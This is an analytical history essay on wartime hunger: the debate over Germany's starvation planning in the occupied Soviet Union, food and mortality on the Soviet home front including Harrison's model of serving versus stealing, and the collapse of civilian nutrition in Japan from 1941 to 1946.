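Historians agree that German policy starved millions of people, but they disagree about how much Germany's own food shortage drove the killing. Tooze and Christian Gerlach, a historian of the German occupation of Belarus, give it a large role. The planning documents support them. Backe and his colleagues calculated in tons, referred constantly to the blockade, and drew up their plan while German reserves were running out. A memorandum that prosecutors read out at Nuremberg, quoted by PHDN, puts combat troops first in line for food, followed by other troops in enemy territory, troops at home, German civilians, and finally the people of the occupied territories.

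The timing of some killings is also consistent with a link to food shortages. The German army cut the rations of non-working prisoners in the autumn of 1941, when it could barely supply its own troops. Gerlach has linked the murder of Jews in Poland in 1942 to that year's food crisis, when Germany was demanding more food deliveries from the occupied countries. However, timing is weaker evidence than a written order, and the Germans had begun to murder Soviet Jews in the summer of 1941, well before this crisis.

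Germany's own food shortage was mild compared with the one it inflicted. The November decree allowed a non-working adult in a Soviet town at most two thirds of a German normal consumer's bread ration, and no meat. Germany faced a ration cut that might have angered its people, and its leaders thought this could lose them the war. Tooze sums up their attitude from 1940 to 1942 as "somebody's going to starve, but it isn't going to be us this time". He traces their fear to the blockade of the First World War, which Germans of all political views believed had killed at least 600,000 people.

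Other historians put more emphasis on racial ideology, which defined who could be sacrificed. Gerhard links food policy to the racist beliefs that the Nazis used to justify killing Jews, Slavs and prisoners of war. Feferman describes an agreement between officials who wanted the food and Nazis who wanted to punish the Jews, whom they blamed for the hunger of the First World War and Germany's defeat.

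The best evidence for this view is that the occupiers treated people of similar economic value differently. Under the November decree, all Jews received the children's ration, half of what a non-working adult could get, even though many Jews worked for the Germans. If rations had depended only on usefulness, a Jewish mechanic would have received the same ration as any other mechanic. In the May guidelines, the planners also distinguished between ethnic groups. They called the Great Russians permanent enemies of Europe but wanted to treat Belarusians and Lithuanians more gently if possible, partly to set them against the Russians.

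Economic and political interests still limited the influence of ideology. The planners exempted the oil region beyond the Caucasus, although it could not feed itself. They also wanted to feed Belgium and France before Russia because they considered Belgian and French factories more valuable. Inside Germany, Jews received smaller rations than other people but did not starve in large numbers. Feferman attributes the absence of mass starvation to the better general food supply and the government's reluctance to disturb the German public.

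Dieckmann and Quinkert reject the choice between ideology and pragmatism. German officials justified starvation as a necessity of war, but their ideas about what the war required already included the belief that some lives were worth more than others. This is the most convincing reading of the May guidelines, which combine calculations of horse feed with claims about the eternal enmity of the Russians. Germany wanted to take so much food in 1941 and 1942 partly because it faced a shortage, and racism helps explain why its officials were willing to let millions die to get it.

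### Was there a single plan?

The historian Alex J. Kay argues that the meeting of 2 May 1941 was as important as the Wannsee conference of January 1942, at which officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. In Kay's view, leading civil servants and military men knowingly agreed to starve millions. Arnold and Lübbers object that nobody knows exactly who attended. They argue that Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east, and Alfred Jodl, a senior general, were absent because both had another meeting that day. They read the record as a list of demands that Backe made on Hitler's instructions, and see no proof that everyone present approved.

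They also point out that Hitler never signed the order on economic policy that the meeting was supposed to discuss. Thomas had asked whether Germany should exploit the Soviet economy or cannibalise it, and he wanted to keep useful factories running. The "Green File", the general economic instructions for the invasion, was less radical than the guidelines of Backe's agricultural section. Even Kay calls the starvation policy a concept and thinks the planners had no clear idea how to carry it out. Johannes Hürter, who studied the German generals in the east, prefers the term "hunger calculus" to "hunger plan".

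Some of the evidence used to prove that there was a Hunger Plan is weak. Backe killed himself in prison in April 1947, a week after prosecutors accused him of being its author, and Gerhard warns against treating his suicide as proof that the plan existed. The guidelines of 23 May, which described the policy as approved by the highest authorities, are much stronger evidence. Tooze adds that commanders behind the front received written instructions not to give food to starving Russians, on the grounds that Germany's survival was at stake.

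These documents do not show that the whole leadership agreed on a detailed scheme, and the autumn ration decrees show how quickly the occupiers departed from it. But Arnold and Lübbers themselves accept that Backe worked out the idea of mass starvation on Hitler's instructions. A month before the invasion, German officials predicted the famine in writing and opposed sending the grain that could have prevented it.

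## The Soviet Union, 1941–1945: an economy near collapse

East of the front line, the Soviet government tried to feed its people, but it had lost much of its best farmland and was putting most of the country's output into the war. In 1942 civilian uses received about a third as much as in 1940, and people starved in factory towns far from the fighting.

### Output and what the war left of it

By November 1942 Germany held territory where 42 percent of the Soviet population had lived before the war, according to the Soviet figures in Haynes's *The USSR Home Front and World War II*. *Life and Death on Stalin's Home Front* (Goldman 2021) reports that the government had evacuated more than 2,400 industrial enterprises and up to 25 million people ahead of the German advance. Between 1940 and 1942 the armed forces grew from 5 to 11 million, while the rest of the working population shrank from 82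 to 43 million.

In *The Soviet Union* (1998), Harrison rebuilt the national accounts for these years from wartime archives and more than 250 series of physical output. The upper rows of the table are in billions of rubles at 1937 prices, rounded. The lower rows compare volumes with 1940.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 254 | 219 | 167 | 185 | 220 |
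| Net imports, mostly aid | 0 | 0 | 8 | 19 | 23 |
| War | 44 | 62 | 101 | 113 | 117 |
| Left for civilian uses | 210 | 157 | 73 | 91 | 126 |
| Arms industry (1940 = 100) | 100 | 160 | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Civilian industry (1940 = 100) | 100 | 88 | 40 | 43 | 51 |
| Farming (1940 = 100) | 100 | 63 | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Retail sales (1940 = 100) | 100 | | 37 | 36 | 45 |

The military share of Soviet GNP rose from 17 percent in 1940 to 61 percent in 1942 and 1943. Foreign aid added about 5 percent to the country's own output in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. Excluding this aid, the military share was 56 percent in 1942 and 51 percent in 1943.

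These shares depend heavily on which year's prices are used. By 1943 mass production had cut the price of weapons by about 40 percent, while food at the markets where farmers sold their own produce cost ten times as much as in 1940. Soviet officials calculated that defence took 38 percent of material output in 1942 at that year's prices, but 57 percent at prewar prices. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, put defence at 101 percent of national income for 1943 at prewar prices and less than 30 percent for 1944 at current prices, and considered both results meaningless. Figures for single products are more reliable because Soviet managers, who exaggerated their output, could inflate the value of assorted machinery more easily than a tonnage of coal or grain.

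The size of the fall in consumption is also uncertain. *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison 2008) puts total consumption in 1942 at half its 1940 level, but *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime* (Harrison 2008) puts it at only about 40 percent. Nobody knows exactly how many people remained on the Soviet side, but subtracting evacuees from the prewar population of the occupied territory gives a loss of about 30 percent of the country's population. Consumption per head would then have fallen by about 30 percent on the first figure and by just over 40 percent on the second. Harrison's own estimate for 1943 is a fall of about 40 percent, from a level that rearmament had already reduced.

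### Why households had even less in 1943

In 1943 output grew by 11 percent, aid more than doubled, and 18 billion rubles more went to civilian uses than in 1942. Yet Harrison estimates that household consumption per worker reached its lowest point that year, at perhaps three fifths of the 1940 level. It recovered to four fifths in 1944.

Investment explains much of this. In 1942 gross investment was zero, although buildings and machines were wearing out at a rate of about 12 billion rubles a year, and the country was also using up its stocks of goods. Both left more for households to consume. The country could not continue this way, because arms factories needed steel, power and railways, and in 1943 the government began to invest again.

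Most of the extra output was also not what households needed. The arms industry supplied about half of the growth in GNP in 1943 and farming only a sixth. Meanwhile, between November 1942 and October 1943, the Red Army retook areas where 34 million people had lived before the war. Many had died or left, but those who remained added more to the demand for food than to the supply, because the Germans had stripped the land. Retail sales did not grow in 1943.

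### Farming with half the workers

The number of farm workers fell from 49 million in 1940 to 24 million in 1942, partly because Germany had occupied farmland and partly because men had left for the army and the factories. By 1944 women made up 78 percent of the workers on collective farms, the large farms that Stalin had forced peasants to join in the 1930s. The army had also taken horses, and tractor production had collapsed. Vera Ulianova, who worked on a farm 40 kilometres north of Moscow, remembered eight or ten women harnessing themselves together to pull a plough. Output per farm worker in 1942 was a fifth lower than in 1940.

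The state took a larger share of this smaller output. Between 1940 and 1942, its share of the grain harvest rose from 38 to 47 percent and its share of the meat from 43 to 68 percent, although the meat figures are somewhat too high because of how statisticians weighed the animals. If the grain harvest fell at least as much as overall farm output, villagers had at least a third less grain per farm worker to eat, sow and feed to their animals.

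In the First World War, Russian peasants decided how much grain to keep, and the towns got the rest. Under collective farming, the state took its share first and the peasants lived on what was left. Harrison thinks that Stalin designed collective farms for this purpose and that they helped the Soviet Union survive the war, because peasants who owned their harvests would probably have stopped selling grain. But millions of people starved when the government created the farms, and farming would have been more productive in 1941 without them.

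State rations covered only about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees. Most villagers lived on what the collective farm had left and on potatoes, vegetables and milk from their own small plots. Historians know much less about villagers' diets than about townspeople's, but the surviving accounts describe widespread hardship. German farm families ate more meat in 1918 than before the First World War, but Soviet villagers had no such advantage.

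Some of them did make money. They could sell produce from their plots at collective-farm markets, where the government did not control prices.

| Prices, 1940 = 100 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective-farm markets | 560 | 1,020 | 820 | 470 |
| State shops, without alcohol and tobacco | 109 | 114 | 122 | 132 |

Public-sector wages were only a third higher in 1945 than in 1940, while market prices rose much faster. In 1943 a wage bought at most about an eighth as much at the market as before the war. The markets supplied a quarter of the goods sold that year but took two thirds of the money spent. Farm families could buy little with the money they earned there, and in 1942 they saved nearly two fifths of their cash income. Stalin wiped out most of these savings with a currency reform in 1947.

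### Starvation in the factory towns

Bread supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories in the official rations, and only a privileged minority of workers could live on their rations alone. The others needed a garden, food from a farm run by their factory, or something to sell at the market. Canteens served some 16 billion meals in 1943, about 44 million a day, but they were badly short of supplies. Haynes mentions a factory in Chapaevsk that had 40 spoons for 1,400 workers.

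In *Крепость темная и суровая* ("A Fortress Dark and Stern"), Goldman and Filtzer (2023) quote Raisa Smelaia, who at fourteen worked twelve-hour shifts in a munitions foundry in Kazakhstan. She received a kilogram of bread a day and her mother 300 grams. They watered down soup from the factory canteen, and once Raisa brought home potato peelings from a rubbish heap. Split evenly, the bread gave each of them about 1,560 calories a day, barely enough for even a wholly inactive person to survive. It probably provided less, since Raisa remembered the bread as wet. She developed starvation disease, which Soviet doctors called dystrophy.

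The historian Donald Filtzer used regional death registers to study who died in the towns behind the front. Hessler's *Hunger and War* (2016), a review of the book that included Filtzer's results, describes two waves of deaths. From late 1941 through 1942, the victims were mainly infants, the elderly and the sick. Evacuation had crowded hungry families into trains and unprepared towns, where measles and typhus spread. In 1943 and 1944, the typical victim was a man between 30 and 59 who died of starvation, often combined with tuberculosis. In those two years, starvation and tuberculosis together were the main cause of deaths above the 1940 level in every home-front region Filtzer studied except Moscow.

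According to Goldman, even workers in the arms industry had begun to starve by 1942. Workers who became too weak to meet their output targets could lose part of their rations, which weakened them further. Doctors in besieged Leningrad had already noticed that men starved sooner than women, but could not explain why.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Harrison's statement that no Soviet city except Leningrad suffered a famine. Harrison is right that the state kept supplying the towns, unlike in 1917, and no other city behind Soviet lines lost nearly as large a share of its people as Leningrad did. But the state supplied too little food to keep all industrial workers alive.

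The second wave is not visible in the overall death rate, which rose from 18 per thousand in 1940 to 24 in 1942 and then fell to 9 in 1945. In Siberia, the 1942 rate reached 29 per thousand in the towns, compared with 21 in the countryside. Harrison attributes the national fall after 1942 to the earlier deaths of the most vulnerable people, since conditions had not improved. Births had also dropped, so there were fewer infants to die. The death rate could therefore fall while more working men died of hunger.

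No reliable total exists for hunger deaths behind Soviet lines. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely there in 1942, or about 730,000 in the year, many of them in Leningrad and in labour camps, where one prisoner in five died. This is a cautious minimum, because Leningrad alone could account for most of it. Over the whole war, the Soviet Union suffered about 26.6 million deaths above the peacetime level. Subtracting 8.7 million military deaths and about 13 million deaths in the occupied territories leaves around 5 million civilian deaths behind Soviet lines, though the figure could be nearer 2 million if the total wrongly includes emigrants.

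### What Lend-Lease did for civilians

Most American and British aid went to the Red Army, which fought mainly with Soviet weapons but came to depend on foreign trucks, radios, fuel and food. Civilians benefited indirectly, since the food America sent to soldiers did not have to come from Soviet farms.

Net imports were equal to 11 percent of what was left for civilian uses in 1942 and 21 percent in 1943. Civilians would have lost that much if aid had stopped and the government had kept war spending at the same level. The government would probably have cut both war spending and civilian uses, although Harrison thinks civilian uses might have been cut more.

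Goldman credits Lend-Lease food with helping factories serve a second hot meal and provide special diets for people recovering from starvation. Haynes notes that the Soviet Union also took grain from occupied northern Iran while Iranians were dying in the famine that began in 1942.

### Too little for both the army and civilians

Besides the civilian replacement minimum, below which the population and the capital stock shrink, Harrison describes a military minimum, the war spending needed to replace the army's losses of soldiers and weapons. In 1942 the Soviet Union was losing about 9,000 soldiers a day, killed or captured, so it needed more than 3 million recruits a year just to keep its army the same size.

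The army grew in 1942, so war spending was above its minimum, but civilian spending was below its minimum. The government could have met both minimums only if the military excess was at least as large as the civilian shortfall. Harrison suspects it was smaller.

Harrison presents this as a conjecture. He draws the two minimums as lines on a diagram without estimating either. Depreciation alone makes the civilian shortfall at least 12 billion rubles, or 7 percent of GNP. To test the conjecture, one would also need to know how much food would have prevented the deaths, and how much of the 101 billion rubles of war spending went into enlarging the army.

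Harrison judges that by the middle of the war the Soviet effort could not have lasted more than a few months longer without relief. Relief came from the victories at Stalingrad and Kursk and from growing deliveries of aid.

### When stealing pays better than serving

A war economy can also fail because people stop working for it. Harrison built a model of this in which each citizen chooses between serving the country and stealing from it. He calls those who serve mice and those who steal rats, but insists that the mice are not morally better. Everyone does whichever benefits them more, and that depends on what everyone else is doing.

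People who serve share in the benefits of living in an undefeated country. These benefits shrink as more people steal, because output falls, less of it reaches the army, and defeat becomes more likely. If everybody steals, output and the value of serving both fall to zero.

Thieves can use stolen food and other supplies at once. The first thieves do very well because there is plenty to take, but as their number grows, they have less to share and the authorities watch more closely. Land and machinery are worth stealing mainly if the enemy wins and lets the thieves keep them, because the state will take them back if it survives. Their value to thieves rises as defeat comes closer. The gains from stealing are therefore large when thieves are rare and again when the country is collapsing, but small in between.

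The numbers in the following example are invented, but they have the shape that Harrison describes.

| Share of people who steal | Value of serving | Value of stealing | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 14 | More people steal |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Stable |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | Some thieves return to serving |
| 40% | 6 | 4 | Some thieves return to serving |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | Tipping point |
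| 80% | 2 | 5 | More people steal |
| 100% | 0 | 7 | The war effort has collapsed |

This country can tolerate 10 percent of its people stealing. If a shock raises the share to 40 percent, it drifts back to 10, because people gain more by serving than by stealing. If a shock pushes it past 60 percent, each new thief makes stealing more attractive to the others, and the war effort collapses.

If an invasion destroys some of the country's wealth and lowers the value of serving by 1 at every level, the stable share rises to about 15 percent and the tipping point falls to about 50 percent, so a smaller shock is enough to cause collapse. If the value of serving falls by 3, stealing is always the better choice and collapse is the only stable point. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union in 1942 was in the intermediate position, with its stable point dangerously close to the tipping point.

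Officials often stole rations to eat or sell, and civilians often forged ration cards. In 1941 and 1942 members of many collective farms secretly agreed how to divide the fields among themselves once the Germans arrived. In mid-October 1941 crowds in Moscow rioted and looted because they believed, wrongly, that Stalin had fled. Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy prime minister, ran from room to room in the nearly deserted government offices, answering the telephones so that callers would know somebody was still there.

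Stalin had little to reward loyalty with, so he made disloyalty more dangerous. Orders in August 1941 and July 1942 penalised the families of soldiers who surrendered and put military police behind the lines to shoot men who retreated. Courts often had people shot for food crimes. The government also hid news of defeats and executed people for spreading it. This fits the model, in which expecting defeat is itself a reason to steal.

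Hitler helped Stalin by offering Russians almost nothing. A peasant had little reason to stake a claim to a field if the Germans meant to keep the collective farms and take the grain. More people collaborated in the north Caucasus, where the occupiers did break up some of the farms. This contrast is some of the best evidence for the model, although the region's peoples also had other grievances against Moscow. Lend-Lease also helped Stalin, by adding to the resources that loyal citizens shared.

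Historians disagree about how much the punishments achieved. Goldman finds that the courts enforced the harsh labour laws so poorly that many workers did not fear punishment, and that managers knew only better conditions would keep people from leaving. Haynes objects that between 1940 and 1945 the courts convicted workers of absence or of quitting without permission 9.8 million times. Most of those convicted lost pay, but about 385,000 people who deserted their jobs during the war went to labour camps. Both accounts can be true, because the state punished workers on a vast scale and many still found it worth leaving.

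Goldman's research also shows that theft did not always harm the war effort. Some managers and local officials illegally diverted food to starving workers, evacuees and children, keeping alive people the official system had failed to feed. Harrison counts helping one's family or village as service if it also helps the country, but nobody could sort millions of such acts into his two categories.

Harrison acknowledges that the model cannot measure how close the Soviet Union came to collapse. No records exist of what people expected to gain from serving or stealing, and conviction figures include only those who were caught. The war effort held, so nobody observed the tipping point. Harrison infers that it was near because the population and capital stock were shrinking and because, among the poorer countries invaded in the two world wars, he finds that only the Soviet Union's economy held together.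 The model also treats collapse as a matter of choice, but a foundry worker dying of hunger and tuberculosis stops producing weapons however loyal he is.

### Resources or morale?

Harrison developed the model partly in reply to Richard Overy. In an earlier essay he had written that "ultimately, economics determined the outcome" of the war, because the Allies produced far more than their enemies. Overy objected in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 1998 that this left no room for "moral, political, technical, and organizational" factors, which also affected how well each country fought.

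Harrison replied that such problems were always easier to solve with plenty of resources, and that failing to solve them was fatal only to countries that were also short of resources. This argument is persuasive for the Allies as a whole. Their combined output was at least twice that of the Axis powers throughout the war, so they could survive many mistakes. But Harrison conceded that the argument does not explain the eastern front, where Soviet output in 1942 was only about 70 percent of Germany's. He concluded that the factors on Overy's list decided the outcome when resources did not clearly favour either side.

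The model assumes that the chance of defeat depends only on how much each side produces for the war, so morale, better generals or a braver army can matter only by changing how many people serve. In his later chapter, Harrison gives feelings more weight and describes love of family and country as a powerful reason to fight when each person would be safer leaving the fighting to others. Haynes cautions that popular support alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union survived, because most workers in every warring country, including Germany, supported their government.

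The strongest support for Overy may be the comparison with 1917. By then Russia's output had fallen about as much as Soviet output had by 1942, and Germany was using only a small part of its army against Russia, yet the Russian war effort disintegrated. The Soviet Union devoted a larger share of its output to the war, under a much heavier attack, and held together. Its resources were at least as strained as Russia's had been, but its government could take grain from the villages and deliver it to soldiers and arms workers.

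## Japan, 1941–1946: the collapse of civilian nutrition

Before the war Japan got about a fifth of its food from overseas, and by the summer of 1945 it had lost most of the ships that carried this food. The average diet, never generous, fell to between 1,700 and 1,800 calories a day. As in Germany, hunger in the cities was worst after the surrender.

### A diet that came partly by sea

Rice supplied more than 60 percent of Japan's calories before the war, according to Hayami's *Japan's Rice Policy in Historical Perspective* (1975). Mountains cover most of the country, and although farmers used a great deal of labour and fertilizer on the remaining land, they could not feed everyone. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) estimates that about 20 percent of the country's calories came from overseas, including Japan's colonies.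 Japan imported about a fifth of its rice, much of it from Korea and Taiwan, as well as more than half of its salt, soybeans and maize and almost all of its sugar. It also imported phosphate rock for fertilizer, four fifths of it from outside Asia in 1940.

Japan had little room to cut food consumption. In *Health Shocks, Recovery and the First Thousand Days*, Schneider, Ogasawara and Cole (2021) compare Japan's income per head in 1936 with that of Bangladesh in 2018. By a rough estimate, 45 percent of Japanese children were already too short for their age by modern standards. Japan's food supply in the 1920s and 1930s provided about 2,325 calories per person a day, while Britain's provided 3,000.

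### Guns before rice

Akira Hara's chapter *Japan: guns before rice* (1998) dates the shift to a war economy to 1937, when full-scale war with China began. The government then allocated scarce materials directly through its Materials Mobilization Plan, which set quantities for individual commodities. *Development of the Material Mobilization Plan in a bird eye view* (2026) calculates that until 1944 the plan covered about half of Japan's total supply of goods. Civilian industries got what the armed forces and the arms factories could spare. Takeda (2004), in *Livelihood of Populace in Wartime*, reports that the supply of cotton cloth had fallen to 14 percent of its 1937 level by 1941 and to 8 percent by 1943.

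Takeda also gives an index of personal consumption for Japan and Germany.

| 1937 = 100 | 1938 | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 99 | 94 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 61 |
| Germany | 106 | 114 | 106 | 103 | 93 | 91 | 83 |

Household consumption in Japan had already fallen by almost a fifth before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The steepest fall came in 1944, although the economy was still growing. The summary report of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey puts national product at 41 billion yen in 1942 and 50 billion in 1944, at constant prices. War spending rose from 31 to 52 percent of national product over the same period, so the amount left for everything else fell from about 28 billion yen to 24 billion. Food made up half of that remainder in 1944.

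Harrison's overview puts the military share for 1944 much higher, at 76 percent. If that share is applied to the Survey's figure for national product, 12 billion yen would have been left for all other uses, no more than the value of the food. The two estimates must therefore be based on different definitions of war spending or output.

The index probably understates the fall in consumption, because households were buying more and more on the black market, at prices that official statistics missed. *Interpolation of Japanʼs Household Consumption during World War II* (Koike 2020) allows for these purchases and puts consumption per head in 1944 at just over half its 1940 level, compared with about 70 percent in the older statistics. In 1945 it was still around half, roughly the level of 1875–1880. By Koike's estimates, urban households in 1945 consumed 30 to 40 percent of what they had in 1940,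 and farm households 60 to 70 percent.

Takeda argues that the difference from Germany was political, because the Nazis had come to power through a mass movement and could not betray their supporters, while the Japanese government never took account of ordinary people's lives. This explanation relies on the older view that Hitler spared German consumers, which Overy and others have largely overturned. It also leaves out what Germany took from occupied Europe. Japan conquered rice-growing countries too, but it had to bring their rice home by sea.

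### How the food supply broke down

Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of large merchant ships. The army and navy took nearly 4.1 million tons, leaving 1.9 million for the civilian economy. The army, navy and civilian fleets operated separately, so ships often sailed empty in opposite directions while goods waited on the docks. The government had expected the armed forces to return many of the ships after the first conquests, but the forces needed the ships to supply distant garrisons.

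American submarines sank ships faster than Japan could build them. The shipping tonnage available to civilians peaked in September 1942. In the 16 months to the end of 1944, submarines alone sank 3 million tons of shipping. Convoys reduced some of the danger, but ships had to wait for one another, take longer routes and travel at the speed of the slowest. Between 1941 and 1944, yearly imports of 16 bulk goods, including rice, soybeans and salt, fell from 20 million tons to 10 million, and only 2.7 million tons arrived in the first half of 1945.

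At first the government could choose which imports to cut, and it gave iron and steel the highest priority for most of the war. In April 1945 food was so short that the government reversed this policy and assigned almost all the remaining ships to carry food and salt. That decision is hard to reconcile with Takeda's claim that the government never considered civilians, though by then hunger also threatened the war effort.

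American bombers had begun laying mines in Japanese waters on 27 March. They closed the straits at Shimonoseki, the country's most important shipping crossroads, and eventually mined every major port facing Korea, where food from Korea and Manchuria now had to land. Mines sank or disabled more than 670,000 tons of shipping, and damaged ships could not reach the repair yards. At the surrender in August, Japan had only 12 percent of its original fleet in working order in home waters.

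Food production at home also fell. The army drafted young farmers. Phosphate for fertilizer stopped arriving from outside Asia after 1941, and supplies from the conquered south ended when American forces cut the sea route. The fishing catch fell to less than half its prewar size because the navy had requisitioned boats, the remaining crews had little fuel and little hemp for nets, and fewer waters were safe.

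The Survey considered it impossible to separate the effects of all these causes on the economy, but the published figures allow some rough estimates for food.

| Cause | What changed by 1945 | Approximate effect per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rice imports | Down 90 percent from prewar | 225 to 250 fewer calories a day |
| Smaller fishing catch | Down by more than half | 20 fewer calories and 4 fewer grams of protein a day |
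| Food burned in air raids | 221,000 tons destroyed | About six days' food, lost once |
| Less fertilizer and farm labour | Smaller harvests | No separate estimate |
| Railway damage | Main lines almost intact | Probably small |

The first estimate assumes that rice provided 60 percent of calories and that a fifth of it came from overseas. According to Schneider and colleagues, food supplies fell by 312 calories a day between 1941 and 1945, and by about 530 from the average of the 1920s and 1930s. On these figures, lost rice imports would explain up to three quarters of the wartime fall, or just under half of the fall since the prewar decades. The three-quarters figure is an upper limit because imports from the colonies had already shrunk before 1941. The third estimate treats all the burned food as grain.

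Bombing destroyed many local delivery systems in the cities but did little damage to the main railways. Trains were running through Hiroshima 48 hours after the atomic bomb. But the railways had too little capacity to replace coastal shipping, especially after July 1945, when American carrier planes sank or damaged all twelve rail ferries from the northern island of Hokkaido.

The bad rice harvest of 1945 came in the autumn, after the surrender, so it could not have caused that summer's hunger. It did make hunger much worse the following year.

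### The ration and what people ate

The government took control of rice supplies in 1939, and by 1942 it also had a monopoly on wheat, barley and rye, according to Wright (2010). Fruit and vegetable prices rose by 87 percent and seafood prices by 107 percent before the government froze the prices of perishable foods. Rice rationing began in the six largest cities in April 1941 and covered the whole country by July 1942.

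A typical adult received 330 grams of rice a day, worth about 1,150 calories. The amount varied by age, sex and type of work, and a child's staple ration covered only 35 to 50 percent of normal energy use. Even these amounts were upper limits, which officials often cut when supplies were short. As rice ran out, they replaced part of it with wheat, barley, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The ration's nominal calories might stay the same, but families could no longer easily buy those other foods to supplement their rice. In the last months of the war the government reduced the ration to 301 grams, or about 1,050 calories.

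British rations were small too, but a hungry worker could buy more bread. In Japan the staple food itself was rationed, so anyone who needed more had to grow it, barter for it or buy it illegally.

There are several estimates of how much people had to eat in total.

| Calories per person per day | Before the Pacific war | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Bombing Survey | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,680 (summer) |
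| Schneider and colleagues | 2,105 (1941) | | 1,793 (whole year) |

Both imply a fall of about 15 percent after 1941. Takeda describes a steeper decline, to two thirds of the 1930s level by 1945, while the figures in Schneider and colleagues imply a fall to 77 percent.

Household surveys in six cities in July 1945 found slightly better diets, with average intake ranging from 1,677 calories per person a day in Kyoto to 2,026 in Yamaguchi, in the south-west. If the Survey's national average of 1,680 is correct, these city households ate about as much as the average Japanese or more, which is odd because farm families generally ate better than townspeople. Either the Survey's figure is too low or these households were better off than most.

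An average of 1,680 calories a day was less severe than it appears, because it includes children and Japanese adults were small. Nutritionists in the later occupation surveys assumed that an average person needed about 82 percent as much as a grown man, so 1,680 calories per person equals about 2,050 per man. By FAO's equation, a young man weighing 55 kilograms needs about 1,840 calories to survive if he is wholly inactive, and 2,130 to meet the minimum for emergency relief. The average diet in the summer of 1945 fell between the two. People could live on it for some time, but they could not do a normal day's work without losing weight.

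Most households managed by finding food beyond the ration. In the places researchers studied, the black market supplied at most 9 percent of staple foods in 1944 but 10 to 69 percent of vegetables, fish and meat. By July 1945 people in the six cities were getting 16 to 36 percent of their calories outside the ration. Townspeople travelled to the countryside to buy from farmers at black-market prices, so families with money, time and a farming area nearby had an advantage. Few comparable records of those prices survive.

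Schneider and colleagues doubt that sharing civilian food more evenly would have ended the shortage. Children's growth suffered in nearly every prefecture, so no large region had food to spare. Nobody can say how much it would have helped to give civilians the same priority as soldiers. The occupation authorities later found that the armed forces had seized and stored large amounts of food. The authorities took possession of about 30,000 tons of biscuits and canned goods, less than half a kilogram for each person in Japan.

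### Growth, disease and absence from work

Children's heights provide the strongest evidence of physical harm. Schools measured their pupils until 1939 and again from 1948. Schneider and colleagues modelled how children born between 1931 and 1933, whose last measurements came before the worst years, would have grown in peacetime. They compared this with the actual growth of children born between 1934 and 1936. The war left boys about 3.0 centimetres and girls 1.7 centimetres shorter than expected, and delayed their growth spurts by roughly half a year.

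These children had lived through the shortages in late childhood and adolescence. Those who were babies or toddlers during the war later caught up, probably because food and medical care improved greatly in the 1950s. Some of the older children may have caught up too. They were last measured between 1948 and 1950, before diets had fully recovered, so the loss in adult height could be smaller than the estimate. The method also cannot separate the effects of wartime hunger from those of the hunger of 1946 and 1947.

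The protein supply hardly changed during the war, because soybeans kept arriving from Manchuria and partly made up for the lost fish. But the diet had little fat and few vitamins. The Survey reports a major increase in tuberculosis and in beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1. How much tuberculosis increased is uncertain because doctors did not have to report cases. Poor medical care made every illness more dangerous. The number of doctors treating civilians fell from 67,612 in 1941 to 11,136 in 1944.

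The clearest records of death from hunger come from Matsuzawa Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Tokyo. The share of patients who died rose from 13.6 percent in 1943 to 40.9 percent in 1945, and the hospital attributed 62 percent of the deaths in 1945 to undernutrition. Because these patients could not go out to the villages for food, the hospital's death rate shows how inadequate the official supply was, but it is a poor guide to deaths among people who could look for food elsewhere.

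Hunger also kept people from working. Factories lost 20 percent of their working hours in 1944 and more than 40 percent in July 1945 to absence, illness, air-raid alerts and idle machinery. In interviews with a cross-section of civilians for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), about two in five workers admitted missing more than 14 days of work in 1945 before the surrender. The most common reason was sickness, followed by the need to provide for their families, which could mean spending a day buying sweet potatoes from a farmer. That food may have enabled the worker to return the next morning.

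### The hungry summer of 1946

The surrender ended the naval war, but Japan had few ships left and had lost its colonies. By August 1946 about 5 million soldiers and settlers had returned from overseas and needed food, although many of the 2 million Koreans in Japan had left. The Allied occupation and the Japanese government kept the staple ration at its low mid-1945 level and could not always supply even that. They raised it by about a fifth in November 1946.

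To keep imports as low as possible, the occupation authorities needed to know what people were eating. They had the Japanese government begin quarterly surveys in Tokyo in December 1945 and soon extend them to other cities and rural areas. Each full round included physical examinations of about 150,000 people and recorded the diets of half of them. The results in the table come from the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *A Review Covering a Resume of the Problems, Accomplishments and Future Programs*, which covers the occupation's health work to August 1947.

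| Calories per person per day | Tokyo | Of which ration | Eight other cities | Of which ration | Rural areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1945 | 1,971 | 1,080 | | | |
| February 1946 | | | 1,677 (four cities) | 1,092 | 1,952 |
| May 1946 | 1,352 | 775 | 1,613 | 1,077 | 2,022 |
| August 1946 | 1,823 | 1,276 | 1,567 | 807 | 1,978 |
| November 1946 | 2,051 | 1,342 | 1,968 | 1,157 | 2,356 |
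| February 1947 | 1,921 | 934 | 1,884 | 1,216 | 2,165 |

Diets changed with the harvest. In December 1945 people in Tokyo were eating well over 400 grams of sweet potatoes a day. Farmers had greatly expanded the crop because it yields a lot of food per acre, but it did not keep beyond January. By May 1946 it was nearly gone, and the ration had shrunk as well. The average diet in Tokyo then provided the equivalent of about 1,640 calories for a grown man, less than an inactive man of 55 kilograms needs to survive. By August Tokyo's ration had recovered, mainly because of imported food, but shortages had spread elsewhere. In four of the eight other cities, intake fell to around 1,300 calories.

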